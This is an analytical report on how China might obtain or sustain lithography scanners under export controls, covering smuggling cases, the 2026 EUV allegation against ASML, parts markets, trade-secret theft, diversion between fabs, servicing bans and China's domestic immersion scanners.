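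The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) counts 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts, together worth about $126 million. The company settled for $252 million, which the bureau says was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows.

The exporter in this case was the toolmaker itself, which was applying for licences to supply SMIC during the same period, so the case shows little about whether a smuggler could obtain a machine against its maker's wishes. The legality of a shipment could also depend on where it came from and who was involved. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, describes an etching chamber that Lam Research could not export from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab. Lam could lawfully supply the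 same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, provided that no US citizens or residents took part.

### The June 2026 allegation about an EUV machine

At a meeting in April, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of their EUV machines might be in China, Hawkins and Leonard reported in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* (Bloomberg, 19 June 2026). The meeting also covered ASML's investments in the United States. The Commerce Department did not respond when Bloomberg asked whether it had any evidence.

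Other senior officials, speaking anonymously, alleged more narrowly that ASML had shipped China the special equipment used to transport EUV machines, along with components that could go into one. They called the proof too sensitive to disclose and would not say whether they had seen evidence of an actual machine. They also would not explain why, if they had such evidence, the government had not punished anyone or tightened its policy.

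ASML had been handing out a paper in Washington since April to show that China had no EUV machines. The paper listed 314 machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, all outside China. ASML wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity", and that customers could not move a machine without its help. After Bloomberg published its report, ASML added that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, nor any parts or equipment "specially designed" for one.

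The count and the connection data are good evidence about the 314 working machines, because each is in the fab of a known customer who would miss it. They are weaker evidence about the 26 decommissioned ones, which presumably no longer send ASML any data. ASML has told American officials that it knows exactly where those are too, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

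The denial about parts covers only what ASML shipped, so it does not rule out sales by ASML's suppliers or by second-hand dealers. It also does not cover parts that EUV and DUV machines share.

The Dutch government backed ASML. The foreign ministry said that all listed equipment, components and technology need a licence and that it enforces the rules very strictly, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said that the customs service would handle any investigation and that prosecutors would step in if it found a crime. He went to Washington in late June to defend Dutch enforcement, and on 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the American claim.

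Most specialists doubted that a whole machine had reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea, and that an EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes. American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

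Others suggested what might have prompted the claim. Some experts The Economist consulted thought that EUV components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that Washington might be reacting to Chinese progress with older tools. Asia Times (2026) quoted a pseudonymous Chinese columnist who thought that officials might have mistaken DUV equipment or EUV parts for a complete EUV machine. The columnist added that ASML had no motive, since it could lose the whole Chinese market or its export licences over one illegal sale.

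Nobody had published supporting evidence by 29 July, when Gilli and colleagues examined what China could gain from such a machine. They concluded that Chinese engineers might learn about individual components and some design choices. To make chips in volume, a fab would also need special photoresists, mask-inspection tools that work at the same wavelength, and constant help from ASML's engineers. No later finding appears to have confirmed or disproved the allegation. China looks very unlikely to have a complete EUV machine, but the claim about parts is more plausible.

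### Parts

The most detailed account of restricted parts is *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, 2025), a Reuters investigation published six months before the dispute. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had finished building a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. They said the project was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the final buyer.

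One of them and another source said the prototype contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. All this remains an allegation, though it comes from several people and is fairly specific.

If Potkin's sources are right, parts suitable for an EUV machine had reached China by early 2025 without ASML sending them. American officials could then have had real evidence of EUV parts in China even though ASML's denial was true. But that evidence would not support their claim that ASML itself had shipped the parts.

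Some imports of parts may have been legal. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that the ban on EUV scanners did not cover the optics Zeiss makes for them. They proposed restricting critical components from specific suppliers, which they thought numbered fewer than 100. Reuters found auction listings on an Alibaba platform showing sales of older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. These sales don't prove smuggling, because the equipment could have entered China lawfully years earlier.

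Nobody could realistically assemble a new EUV machine from smuggled parts. Gilli and colleagues estimate that one has over 100,000 components, or about 700,000 counting the parts inside each subsystem, from roughly 5,000 suppliers. Immersion scanners are simpler, but they would be hard to assemble this way for the same reason. Smuggled parts are more useful to a fab that already has a scanner and needs to repair or upgrade it.

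### Stolen designs

Of the four routes, theft of ASML's trade secrets has the strongest proof. In November 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a rival founded by former ASML employees, had stolen trade secrets and induced ASML staff to break their contracts, and it found malice on every count. The following May the court awarded ASML $845 million, mainly for the research costs XTAL had saved, according to ASML (2019). XTAL was bankrupt and could not pay, so ASML received XTAL's intellectual property instead.

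It is less clear whether the Chinese government was behind the theft. ASML's lead lawyer told the court that it was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". But in April 2019 ASML rejected any suggestion of "Chinese espionage" and said that a handful of its own employees in Silicon Valley had robbed it. Yu, XTAL's founder, has an outstanding arrest warrant in California. An article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Yu went on to run a company called Dongfang in Beijing with ample government support. That support came after the theft and does not prove that the state ordered it.

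A Dutch court has also convicted a former ASML employee, although the files went to a contact in Russia. In July 2025 it sentenced German Aksenov, who had also worked for the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and illegal technical assistance (Vifflin, *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*). The files included information on how to set up chip production lines (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2025). Aksenov could still appeal at the time.

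Recruitment is harder to prosecute than theft, because an engineer may not break any law by applying general experience at a new employer, and an outsider can rarely tell that experience from a trade secret. Potkin reports that the Shenzhen project hired recently retired ASML engineers and gave them identity cards in false names. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, though their confidentiality agreements still bind them.

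Turning stolen designs into machines also takes years. Much of what ASML knows comes from testing and failures in production, and Gilli and colleagues argue that no document or single engineer could pass on more than a fraction of it. Stolen designs and recruited engineers may help China build its own scanners sooner, but they don't help a fab that has just lost its imports.

### Why a scanner is harder to smuggle than a processor

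Export controls on AI processors leak. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Nvidia's restricted H100 was on sale in China in significant quantities because companies elsewhere were re-exporting it. They also reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other chip designers. Processors are small and sell in the millions, so a seller may know little about who ends up with them.

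Scanners are large and scarce, and unknown parties rarely handle them. ASML makes nearly all of the immersion machines and sells them to a short list of chipmakers. A new scanner needs specialists to install and calibrate it, then spare parts and software, whereas a processor works as soon as someone plugs it into a server. ASML also has about 10,000 support engineers stationed in its customers' fabs, according to Gilli and colleagues, and these engineers would notice if a machine disappeared.

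The small number of scanners limits how many China could get by smuggling, even if some attempts succeed. China took an estimated 89 of the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. If a ban sent all 131 to other countries, smugglers would have to obtain about two-thirds of them to restore China's supply. Smuggling even one in 20 would be a scandal, and it would give China only six or seven machines.

These obstacles are smaller for immersion scanners than for EUV machines. China has more than 300 immersion scanners and no EUV machines, so local technicians already know how to operate immersion scanners, and the scanners' owners have spare parts. Smugglers could also draw on used scanners in other countries, which their owners may watch less carefully once they leave a production line.

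Past cases are also a weak guide to how much smuggling a full ban would cause, because a Chinese fab that makes mature chips can still get a licence for an NXT:1980i and has little reason to pay a smuggler. The MATCH Act would change that, probably leading to a few smuggled machines at high prices and much more trade in parts.

### Diversion between neighbouring fabs

A company that diverts a scanner within China avoids most of these obstacles. ASML ships the machine into China with the right papers for a lawful customer, and ASML's engineers install it and get it running. The scanner may then move only a short distance, or not at all.

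Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings that operated as one fab, although the export rules treated them separately. A "wafer bridge", an enclosed automated track, carries wafers between them. One building was on the US Entity List and worked on advanced logic chips. The other officially made only older kinds of chips and could import equipment that the first could not.

With such a bridge, a company can bring the wafers to the scanner and leave the scanner at its licensed location. Suppose the company sends a third of the advanced building's immersion exposures next door. The advanced building's own scanners then spend a third less time on each wafer, so they can process 50% more wafers, as long as the other equipment keeps up. Overlay is less accurate when different machines print the patterns, so the company would do best to keep the most critical layers in the advanced building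 and send out the easier ones.

The same report gives two examples of neighbouring fabs owned by separate companies. Pengjin, an unlisted start-up that planned to make gallium nitride chips, was building a fab across the street from PXW, a listed, Huawei-controlled maker of advanced logic chips. In Shenzhen, Pensun, also unlisted, was building a fab beside a SMIC plant. The report estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. This figure covers all such equipment, and Huawei could have bought much of it lawfully.

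None of this proves diversion, because the authors worked from satellite photographs and company ownership and did not document any tool or wafer going to a forbidden fab. Chip plants often stand close together for ordinary reasons, such as access to power, suppliers and skilled workers. The wafer bridge is better evidence than the neighbouring fabs, because someone paid to build it and its only purpose is to move wafers. Even so, SMIC could have been using it for mature chips.

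Later evidence makes the authors' suspicion more credible but does not confirm it. SwaySure and PST, the chipmakers that the House Select Committee linked to Huawei, bought foreign tools before Washington listed the two companies. In June 2026 US officials told Hawkins and Leonard that ASML was giving SwaySure technical support to help it withstand American rules. The officials gave no details, and SwaySure did not respond to a request for comment. American rules still allowed some foreign business with SwaySure, and Washington could have forced ASML to stop but had not, so the alleged support points more to a gap in the rules than to a breach of them.

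Diversion may sometimes be legal. If a fab bought an NXT:1980i in mid-2023, when the machine generally needed no licence, and later moved it to an advanced line, the fab may not have broken any export rule. Counting only proven violations would miss such cases, although they add as much to China's output of AI chips as illegal ones do.

Patel and colleagues concluded that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control how a buyer uses a tool once it is in China. That is a strong conclusion to draw from inferred cases. However, the argument for countrywide controls only requires that SMIC could divert scanners cheaply and that foreign officials would be unlikely to find out. It does not require proof that SMIC has done so.

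### What inspections and machine data could establish

Inspectors can check whether a scanner is where its owner says it is, but finding out what it prints, and for whom, is much harder.

| Check | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One visit after installation | The scanner reached the licensed fab | Any later move |
| Repeated visits | The scanner is still there | Wafers brought in from another building |
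| Connection data | The scanner has gone offline or is behaving oddly | Where an offline scanner has gone |
| Usage records | How hard the scanner works, and perhaps on what kind of layer | Which company will get the chips |

Patel and colleagues recommend repeating inspections regularly, because a fab can easily change what it makes after the first visit. For linked fabs, inspectors would also need to track wafers between buildings. They could compare a building's output with what its own scanners can handle. If a fab had enough scanners for 20,000 advanced wafers a month but finished 30,000, another building was probably processing some of them. Foreign officials would need Beijing's consent for such an inspection, and a fab with something to hide could refuse to show its production records.

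Patel and colleagues say that all advanced chipmaking equipment reports some information to its manufacturer. If a scanner's records include the number of exposures per wafer and the accuracy the fab demands, ASML might be able to tell 7 nm work from 28 nm work. But Patel and colleagues also say that Chinese national security laws forbid American toolmakers from sharing such data with foreign parties. If those laws also bind ASML, it could know about a diversion but be unable to report it.

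A ban on servicing would probably end most of this reporting, since Chinese fabs would have no reason to keep their scanners connected. Diversion would then be harder to detect, at a time when Chinese fabs had the most reason to attempt it. Patel and colleagues accept the loss of data as a drawback of the stricter American rules they favour, though they are unsure how much the data is worth.

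## Refurbishing, upgrading and maintaining older scanners

China can try to get more out of the immersion scanners it already owns. Chinese fabs have reportedly fitted some older ASML machines with better parts, although nobody has published a measured gain. A bigger uncertainty is how long the existing machines would keep working if ASML stopped servicing them. A servicing ban would probably cut output gradually, over a year or more, but there is little evidence, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the policy.

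Refurbishing means restoring a used scanner to roughly its original performance, usually for a new owner. Upgrading means giving an installed scanner parts or software that make it faster or more accurate than when ASML delivered it. Maintenance only keeps a scanner at its current performance. A fab can add a scanner by refurbishing a used one from abroad, or get somewhat more from its existing scanners by upgrading them.

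An unmodified ASML NXT:1980i can already make 7 nm chips, so upgrades mainly affect how many chips a fab can make and how many of them work. The American Enterprise Institute, which warns that China is "refurbishing" older machines, makes the upgrades sound necessary when it writes that ASML's scanners were upgraded after delivery to make advanced chips.

### The reports of upgraded machines

Accounts of upgraded scanners circulating in early 2026 seem to derive from a single Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott, published on 19 December 2025 and based on anonymous sources. The American Enterprise Institute cites the article, OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* carries its headline, and Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) retells it at more length.

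According to Fudzilla, Chinese fabs bought improved lenses, sensors and wafer stages (the moving tables that carry wafers under the lens) on the secondary market abroad. They shipped the parts to China, where third-party engineers installed them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some parts came from dismantled scanners outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. The installers included former lithography specialists. Tom's Hardware reports that the upgrades took place at several leading fabs, including SMIC's, but Fudzilla says it is unclear whether SMIC and Huawei obtained the full set of parts.

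ASML says it does not support upgrades beyond what the law allows. It is allowed to maintain scanners in China but not to improve their overlay or throughput by more than 1%. For an NXT:1980Di, which has an overlay error of 1.6 nm, a 1% improvement is 0.016 nm, so the limit effectively bans upgrades.

Neither Fudzilla nor Tom's Hardware reports a measured improvement in overlay or speed, or how many machines were upgraded. Olcott's sources believed the upgrades had helped raise China's output of AI chips. But China was also receiving about 90 new immersion scanners a year, which would have raised output too.

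ASML's newer models suggest the most that better parts could achieve. The overlay error between matched machines is about 1.5 nm for the NXT:2050i, judging by figures in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*, and 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Di. Perfectly converting a 1980Di into a 2050i would therefore cut the error by about 40%. A fab that mixed parts from different models without ASML's help would presumably gain much less.

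Small gains can still add up, because a multi-patterned chip goes through so many exposures. Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment ruins 1% of the dies at each of 40 critical exposures, so about 67% survive all 40. If an upgrade halves the loss at each exposure, about 82% survive, and the fab gets 22% more working chips from the same wafers.

Upgrades offer smaller gains in speed. The NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i process up to 295 wafers an hour, and the American Enterprise Institute gives a range of 275 to 330 for the class of scanner that China bought most of in 2024. An upgrade would save time mainly because the fab would strip and reprint badly aligned layers less often.

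### What better parts cannot change

None of these upgrades would let a scanner print finer lines in one exposure. Even ASML's newest immersion models have the same wavelength and numerical aperture as the NXT:1980i. A replacement lens might distort the image less, but a 28 nm pitch would still need quadruple patterning.

| Property | What determines it | Can an upgrade improve it? |
|---|---|---|
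| Wavelength | Type of laser | No |
| Numerical aperture | Lens design and water | No |
| Overlay | Wafer stage, alignment sensors, correction software | Yes |
| Throughput | Stage speed, laser power, time spent measuring | Slightly |
| Reliability | Condition of the parts | Yes, if new parts replace worn ones |

Software may matter as much as hardware. In a 2024 article for ChinaTalk, Graphien explained that ASML had achieved many of its overlay gains with new correction algorithms or ways of taking more measurements. Graphien suggested that ASML could satisfy the export rules by sending its better scanners in China a remote update that limited their overlay to 2.5 nm, which a later update could reverse. There is no sign that ASML has done so. Software also matters when a fab installs a better sensor, because the sensor improves overlay only if the scanner's software uses its readings.

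### The second-hand market

These accounts don't identify any dealers or give prices or sales volumes. The likely sellers include owners of dismantled scanners outside China, intermediaries who conceal the final buyer, and companies that auction older ASML equipment on Chinese websites. Nikon and other competitors also want the business in used machines and refurbished parts, according to *ASML总裁急了* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. Some parts may also leave China. A reader commenting on Graphien's article links to a 2024 Dutch news report and says that Russia gets spare parts for its old ASML machines, apparently mostly through China.

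The supply of good used parts is probably small. A dismantled scanner yields one projection lens and one set of wafer stages, so a fab that wanted to upgrade 50 machines with salvaged parts would need about 50 donor machines. The best stages are in recent models such as the NXT:2050i, which few owners have reason to scrap. China could upgrade scanners in large numbers only with newly made parts, either from ASML's suppliers or from Chinese companies that copied the designs. Complete used immersion scanners are also hard to find because few owners have reason to give them up, so refurbishing is unlikely to add many machines to China's fleet.

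Governments would struggle to stop a trade in parts. Toolmakers design many components to be replaceable, and Tom's Hardware points out that officials cannot easily tell a like-for-like repair from an upgrade, especially when a third party does the work. According to Graphien, restricted and unrestricted ASML models also share most of their spare parts. A part that a mature fab bought legally would therefore often fit a scanner at an advanced fab.

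### What servicing involves

A scanner drifts out of adjustment in normal use. Engineers have to recalibrate it regularly, replace parts of the light source, lens and wafer stage on fixed schedules, and update the software when the fab changes its process, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Chinese fabs do some of the daily upkeep themselves, but they still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate and repair the core modules and to trace difficult faults.

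In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.29 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrading machines its customers already owned. That was about 28% of its revenue and two-thirds more than a year earlier.

No published failure data show what would go wrong first without ASML, but the way a scanner works suggests some likely problems.

| Part | What goes wrong | Effect on the fab |
|---|---|---|
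| Calibration | Settings for the stage, sensors and lens drift | Overlay worsens while the machine keeps running |
| Light source | Electrical discharges wear the laser's electrodes and its gas degrades | Exposures slow down, and eventually the machine stops |
| Immersion hood | The part that holds water under the lens wears or gets dirty | Bubbles, droplets and particles cause more defects |
| Optics | Ultraviolet light slowly damages glass and coatings | The image becomes uneven or distorted |
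| Software | Faults go uncorrected and settings become outdated | New processes are harder to introduce |

Calibration drift would probably cause the first problems, particularly on 7 nm lines, where overlay tolerances are tight. Local engineers could correct some of it. The light source is more likely to stop a scanner completely, because it wears with use. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, makes light sources for ASML scanners, so the US can restrict some of these parts without Dutch cooperation.

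Lenses should last longer, but they would be the hardest part for China to replace. Even the flagship Chinese scanner that Huawei is helping to develop depends on Zeiss lenses, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

### How long scanners might last without ASML

The best-known figure is the American Enterprise Institute's claim that these scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. The institute cites CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), which attributes the figure to one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing, so both think tanks rely on the same source. A scanner that misses a service does not necessarily stop working. CNAS expects that cutting off maintenance would "significantly degrade" the fleet in a year.

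CNAS also writes that only ASML can provide this maintenance. The day CNAS published that claim, the Financial Times reported that third-party engineers were replacing wafer stages and lenses in Chinese fabs, which is presumably harder than much of the routine maintenance.

The engineer Graphien wrote in 2024 that immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. Without parts, though, Graphien expected each one to eventually become an idle "boat anchor". Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* was more pessimistic about the same proposal, reporting that ASML's advanced scanners in China might become inoperable the following year.

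ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects much less disruption because others would immediately take over the maintenance under another brand, according to 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*.

| Source | Expected effect of a cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | Serious degradation within a year | Cites one unnamed expert on maintenance intervals |
| Graphien, 2024 | Normal running for months or longer, then machines fall idle for lack of parts | The author's own experience |
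| Tom's Hardware, 2024 | Advanced scanners may be inoperable the next year | News report |
| 虎嗅网, 2026 | Some machines keep running, but repairs get steadily harder | Unsourced analysis |
| Fouquet, 2026 | Other technicians take over at once | Knowledge of the machines, and a financial interest in servicing them |

These forecasts remain untested, because ASML was still allowed to service scanners in China in 2026. In April 2024 the Biden administration urged the Dutch government to stop companies servicing restricted equipment in China, according to *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024). Later that year Bloomberg reported that the Dutch intended to let ASML's licences for scanner parts expire.

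Graphien's forecast also fits poorly with the warning from @lithos_graphein, probably the same engineer, that a Chinese toolmaker would take over the abandoned scanners and copy them. If it succeeded, many of the machines would not sit idle. Both predictions could come true if Chinese companies needed several years to learn the work and lost some scanners in the meantime.

### Who would take over the work

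Chinese fabs are already building their own maintenance capacity, according to 快科技. The 虎嗅网 article predicts that they will combine in-house engineers, stockpiled parts and third-party service companies, but it does not name any of those companies. The engineers in the Financial Times report are the best evidence that independent specialists can work on these machines, though the report does not show that they could maintain hundreds of them.

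快科技 also lists Nikon and Canon among the companies able to repair DUV machines. They would be poor substitutes for ASML under the MATCH Act, because it is meant to bind Japanese companies as well as Dutch ones. Canon is also not an established maker of immersion scanners. The fabs themselves, Chinese toolmakers and any engineers who left ASML's Chinese operations would have to do most of the work.

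The amount of labour needed to service China's immersion scanners looks manageable. If each of the 343 scanners needs a specialist service every six months, that makes 686 services a year, or about 13 a week. China would need 13 teams if each service occupied one team for a week, or about 57 if it took a month. Finding that many people who can diagnose a fault in a lens or wafer stage would be harder, and they would also need the right parts and software.

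CNAS argues that one advantage of a ban is that China has few high-end lithography engineers and would have to choose between using them to repair old scanners and using them to develop new ones. This argument is reasonable for the first year or two. Over a longer period, engineers who repair ASML's machines would also learn things that help them design their own.

### What happened when other suppliers left

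At a Semafor event in November 2026, Fouquet said that fabs have kept running after some of ASML's peers stopped servicing their tools. He did not name the companies, but the American toolmakers are the obvious candidates, because US rules have barred them from maintaining equipment in advanced Chinese fabs without a licence since October 2022. However, Chinese companies make their own etching and deposition tools in quantity, so a fab that cannot repair an American machine may be able to replace it with a Chinese one, which it cannot yet do with an immersion scanner.

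Some of ASML's own scanners provide a closer comparison. In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that the company could not use American content when servicing a limited number of systems in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. If those systems included the ones at SMIC's advanced fabs, SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips despite losing ASML's American parts. It may have relied on stockpiles or on parts made elsewhere, and ASML's engineers could still help.

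The claim about Russia is weaker evidence. It suggests that a country under sanctions can find parts for old ASML machines, but immersion scanners are more complex, and China, which reportedly acted as the middleman for Russia, would itself be under the ban.

### Months or years

Output would fall sharply within months only if an early fault occurred that ASML alone could repair. Chinese engineers have reportedly done harder work than routine servicing. Fabs would also have time to stockpile parts, since the April text of the MATCH Act gives allies at least 150 days to act. Advanced lines could still lose some yield in the first few months if calibration slipped.

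A ban is also unlikely to have almost no effect, because even skilled technicians cannot repair a worn laser or damaged lens without parts, and second-hand dealers probably could not supply an entire fleet for long. A decline in the number of working scanners over several years fits the evidence best, though its speed is unknown. The table shows how many of the 343 scanners would still work at different rates of loss if China added no new ones.

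| Share lost each year | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 326 | 294 |
| 10% | 309 | 250 |
| 25% | 257 | 145 |

Chinese toolmakers hope to build 20 immersion scanners in 2027. If these worked as well as ASML's, they would make up for losing about 6% of China's scanners a year. Losing 25% would remove about 86 machines in the first year, nearly as many as China has recently been importing.

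Production of AI chips would probably fall more slowly than the number of scanners, because Beijing could direct the best engineers and the remaining parts to advanced fabs, and strip scanners at mature fabs for spares. Advanced logic fabs could have bought at most 164 of the scanners directly, and probably bought far fewer. Even in the worst case in the table, the 145 remaining scanners might be enough for today's advanced lines, provided they could still meet the overlay that 7 nm chips need. Chinese carmakers and appliance makers would then bear much of the loss, because the mature fabs that supply them would have given up their scanners.

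## When Chinese-made scanners could replace imports

Chinese-made immersion scanners probably won't replace imports before the early 2030s, though they could take over some of the easier work a few years sooner. A state-owned company in Shanghai began producing them in 2026 and planned to build about five that year, while China has recently imported about 90 a year. Nobody has published figures for the new machines' printing speed or accuracy.

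### The machines announced in July 2026

The Information broke the news on 27 July in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, which cited two people familiar with the matter and did not name the maker. A day later Reuters, citing one anonymous source, named it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna and its shareholders did not respond to questions.

Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Corporate records cited in the Reuters report in The Straits Times show that it was established in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Its two shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are both state-owned. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from two older lithography machine developers, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment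 (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai.

Raaijmakers finds it highly unlikely that an unknown company could suddenly produce a scanner fit for a factory, and thinks the unnamed maker could be SMEE. The two accounts may not conflict, because if Aishengna is mainly a new employer for SMEE's and Yuliangsheng's engineers, its scanner would be the result of their earlier work.

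Planned output was about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the first buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will initially test the scanners on their production lines. CXMT has a strong reason to accept imperfect machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the company should reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020, and that without EUV its newest memory chips need immersion multi-patterning.

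The Aishengna scanner reportedly prints "28nm-class" features in one exposure. That label must refer to the 28 nm node, because lines 28 nm wide are too fine for any immersion scanner to print in one exposure. With multi-patterning, the machine could in principle make 7 nm chips if its overlay is accurate enough.

It is unclear whether the first five machines have reached their buyers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered them. Two days earlier, Reuters had written that they had not yet been delivered, and on 29 October Chiu wrote that leading chipmakers "may receive" a machine later in the year. Some of the confusion may come from earlier prototypes, since Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three machines to fabs for testing by late 2025. As of 9 December, no fab appeared to have announced that a Chinese immersion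 scanner had passed its tests.

### Two decades of attempts

SMEE's record is a reason for caution. According to AI Futures Project, the Chinese government contracted the company in 2002 to develop a dry 193 nm scanner, but SMEE fell well short, and the state had to start a new programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler 248 nm machine, then dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE built a prototype dry 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, in 2011.

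The SSA600 is suitable for 90 nm chips, a generation that leading chipmakers reached in the early 2000s. Tom's Hardware reports that the scanner was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project describes its sales as negligible. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei about visiting a client that still could not get its SMEE scanner to work properly after owning it for a year. China had aimed for domestic companies to supply half of its 90 nm lithography machines by 2020, according to a 2015 government target listed in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

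SMEE's work on immersion scanners is harder to assess. In late 2023 one of its shareholders, Zhangjiang Group, announced online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then withdrew the claim, according to TrendForce. No fab is known to have used that machine in production. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a 248 nm scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm. That error is six times the error between two matched NXT:1980Di machines and far too large for multi-patterning a 7 nm chip.

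SMEE has done better with less demanding equipment. It made lithography machines for packaging finished chips, and in 2025 it spun this business off as AMIES, which claims about 500 installed machines. Raaijmakers' industry sources consider the machines at least as good as the market leader's. In November 2026, SMEE claimed that Chinese companies supplied more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That claim covers dry scanners, so it is weak evidence of where the Aishengna machines' parts come from.

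Yuliangsheng is much younger but seems to have moved faster. It started in 2022 and developed an immersion scanner with help from Huawei, SiCarrier and SMEE. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the machine and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine's design to that of ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from about 2009 and has an overlay error of 3 nm. TrendForce, summarizing the same report, added that Chinese scanners would probably not make chips below 10 nm before 2030.

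### Parts and materials from abroad

According to a Tom's Hardware survey of Chinese toolmakers, many critical components for the new scanners still come from Japan, and delays at Japanese suppliers limited output in 2026 to about five machines. But another article on the site says nobody knows what Japanese equipment, if any, the scanners contain.

If the scanners do depend on Japanese parts, Japan could stop production by restricting exports of those parts. The plan to build 20 machines in 2027 would then require either continued imports or Chinese suppliers that can replace the Japanese ones within a year.

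The scanner also needs other equipment and materials, including a track, which coats each wafer with photoresist before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Engineers have to match the track closely to the scanner. The market figures in this table come from Tom's Hardware.

| Item | Main foreign suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% of the market | Beijing RSLaser has a prototype for 90 and 65 nm-class scanners |
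| Projection lens | Zeiss | No Chinese supplier proven in volume production |
| Photoresist for 193 nm light | Four Japanese companies, with 72.5% | Under 1% of the immersion type |
| Coating and developing track | Tokyo Electron, with about 90% | Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is working on 14 nm |

Photoresist shows how long it can take to turn a working product into significant sales. The Chinese company Nata passed a customer's tests in 2020 and built a plant able to make 50 tonnes of 193 nm resist a year, but had sold little by 2024. The chairman of a rival, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of China's main advanced resists to take another five years.

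The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about light sources because Chinese companies and institutes have been filing many more patents on them. The patents show that they have worked on the problem, but not that their lasers can run for months, as a fab requires.

### From prototype to volume production

A scanner has to meet six requirements before a fab can rely on it. Engineers work on several of them at once, and improving one often makes another worse.

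1. Resolution: the scanner must print fine enough lines. The Aishengna machine reportedly does this for 28 nm chips.
2. Overlay: the scanner must align its layers accurately enough for the chips it makes. A 28 nm fab can tolerate larger errors than a 7 nm fab.
3. Throughput: the scanner must expose enough wafers to pay for itself. Raaijmakers puts the commercial minimum at around 100 an hour, while ASML's best immersion machines exceed 300.
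4. Uptime: it must keep working with few stoppages. SMEE claims a rate of over 92% for its dry scanners, but Aishengna has published no figure.
5. Matching: it must line up its patterns with layers that other scanners have printed, including the ASML machines already in the fab.
6. Fab qualification: the chipmaker must show that wafers from the new scanner yield about as many working chips as wafers from its existing machines.

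Raaijmakers expects speed to cause the most trouble, because the scanner loses accuracy and the water causes more defects as the wafer moves faster. A prototype can therefore print an excellent pattern and still be too slow for a factory. He thinks a Chinese immersion scanner, if one works at all, probably exposes only a handful of wafers an hour. This is a guess, but he points out that Chinese sources never seem to report throughput, which a company with a fast machine would presumably want to advertise.

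ASML's patents now explain how it solved many of these problems. One describes a curtain of carbon dioxide gas that holds the water in place under the lens. Chinese engineers can copy this method for machines sold only in China or look for another way to hold the water in place.

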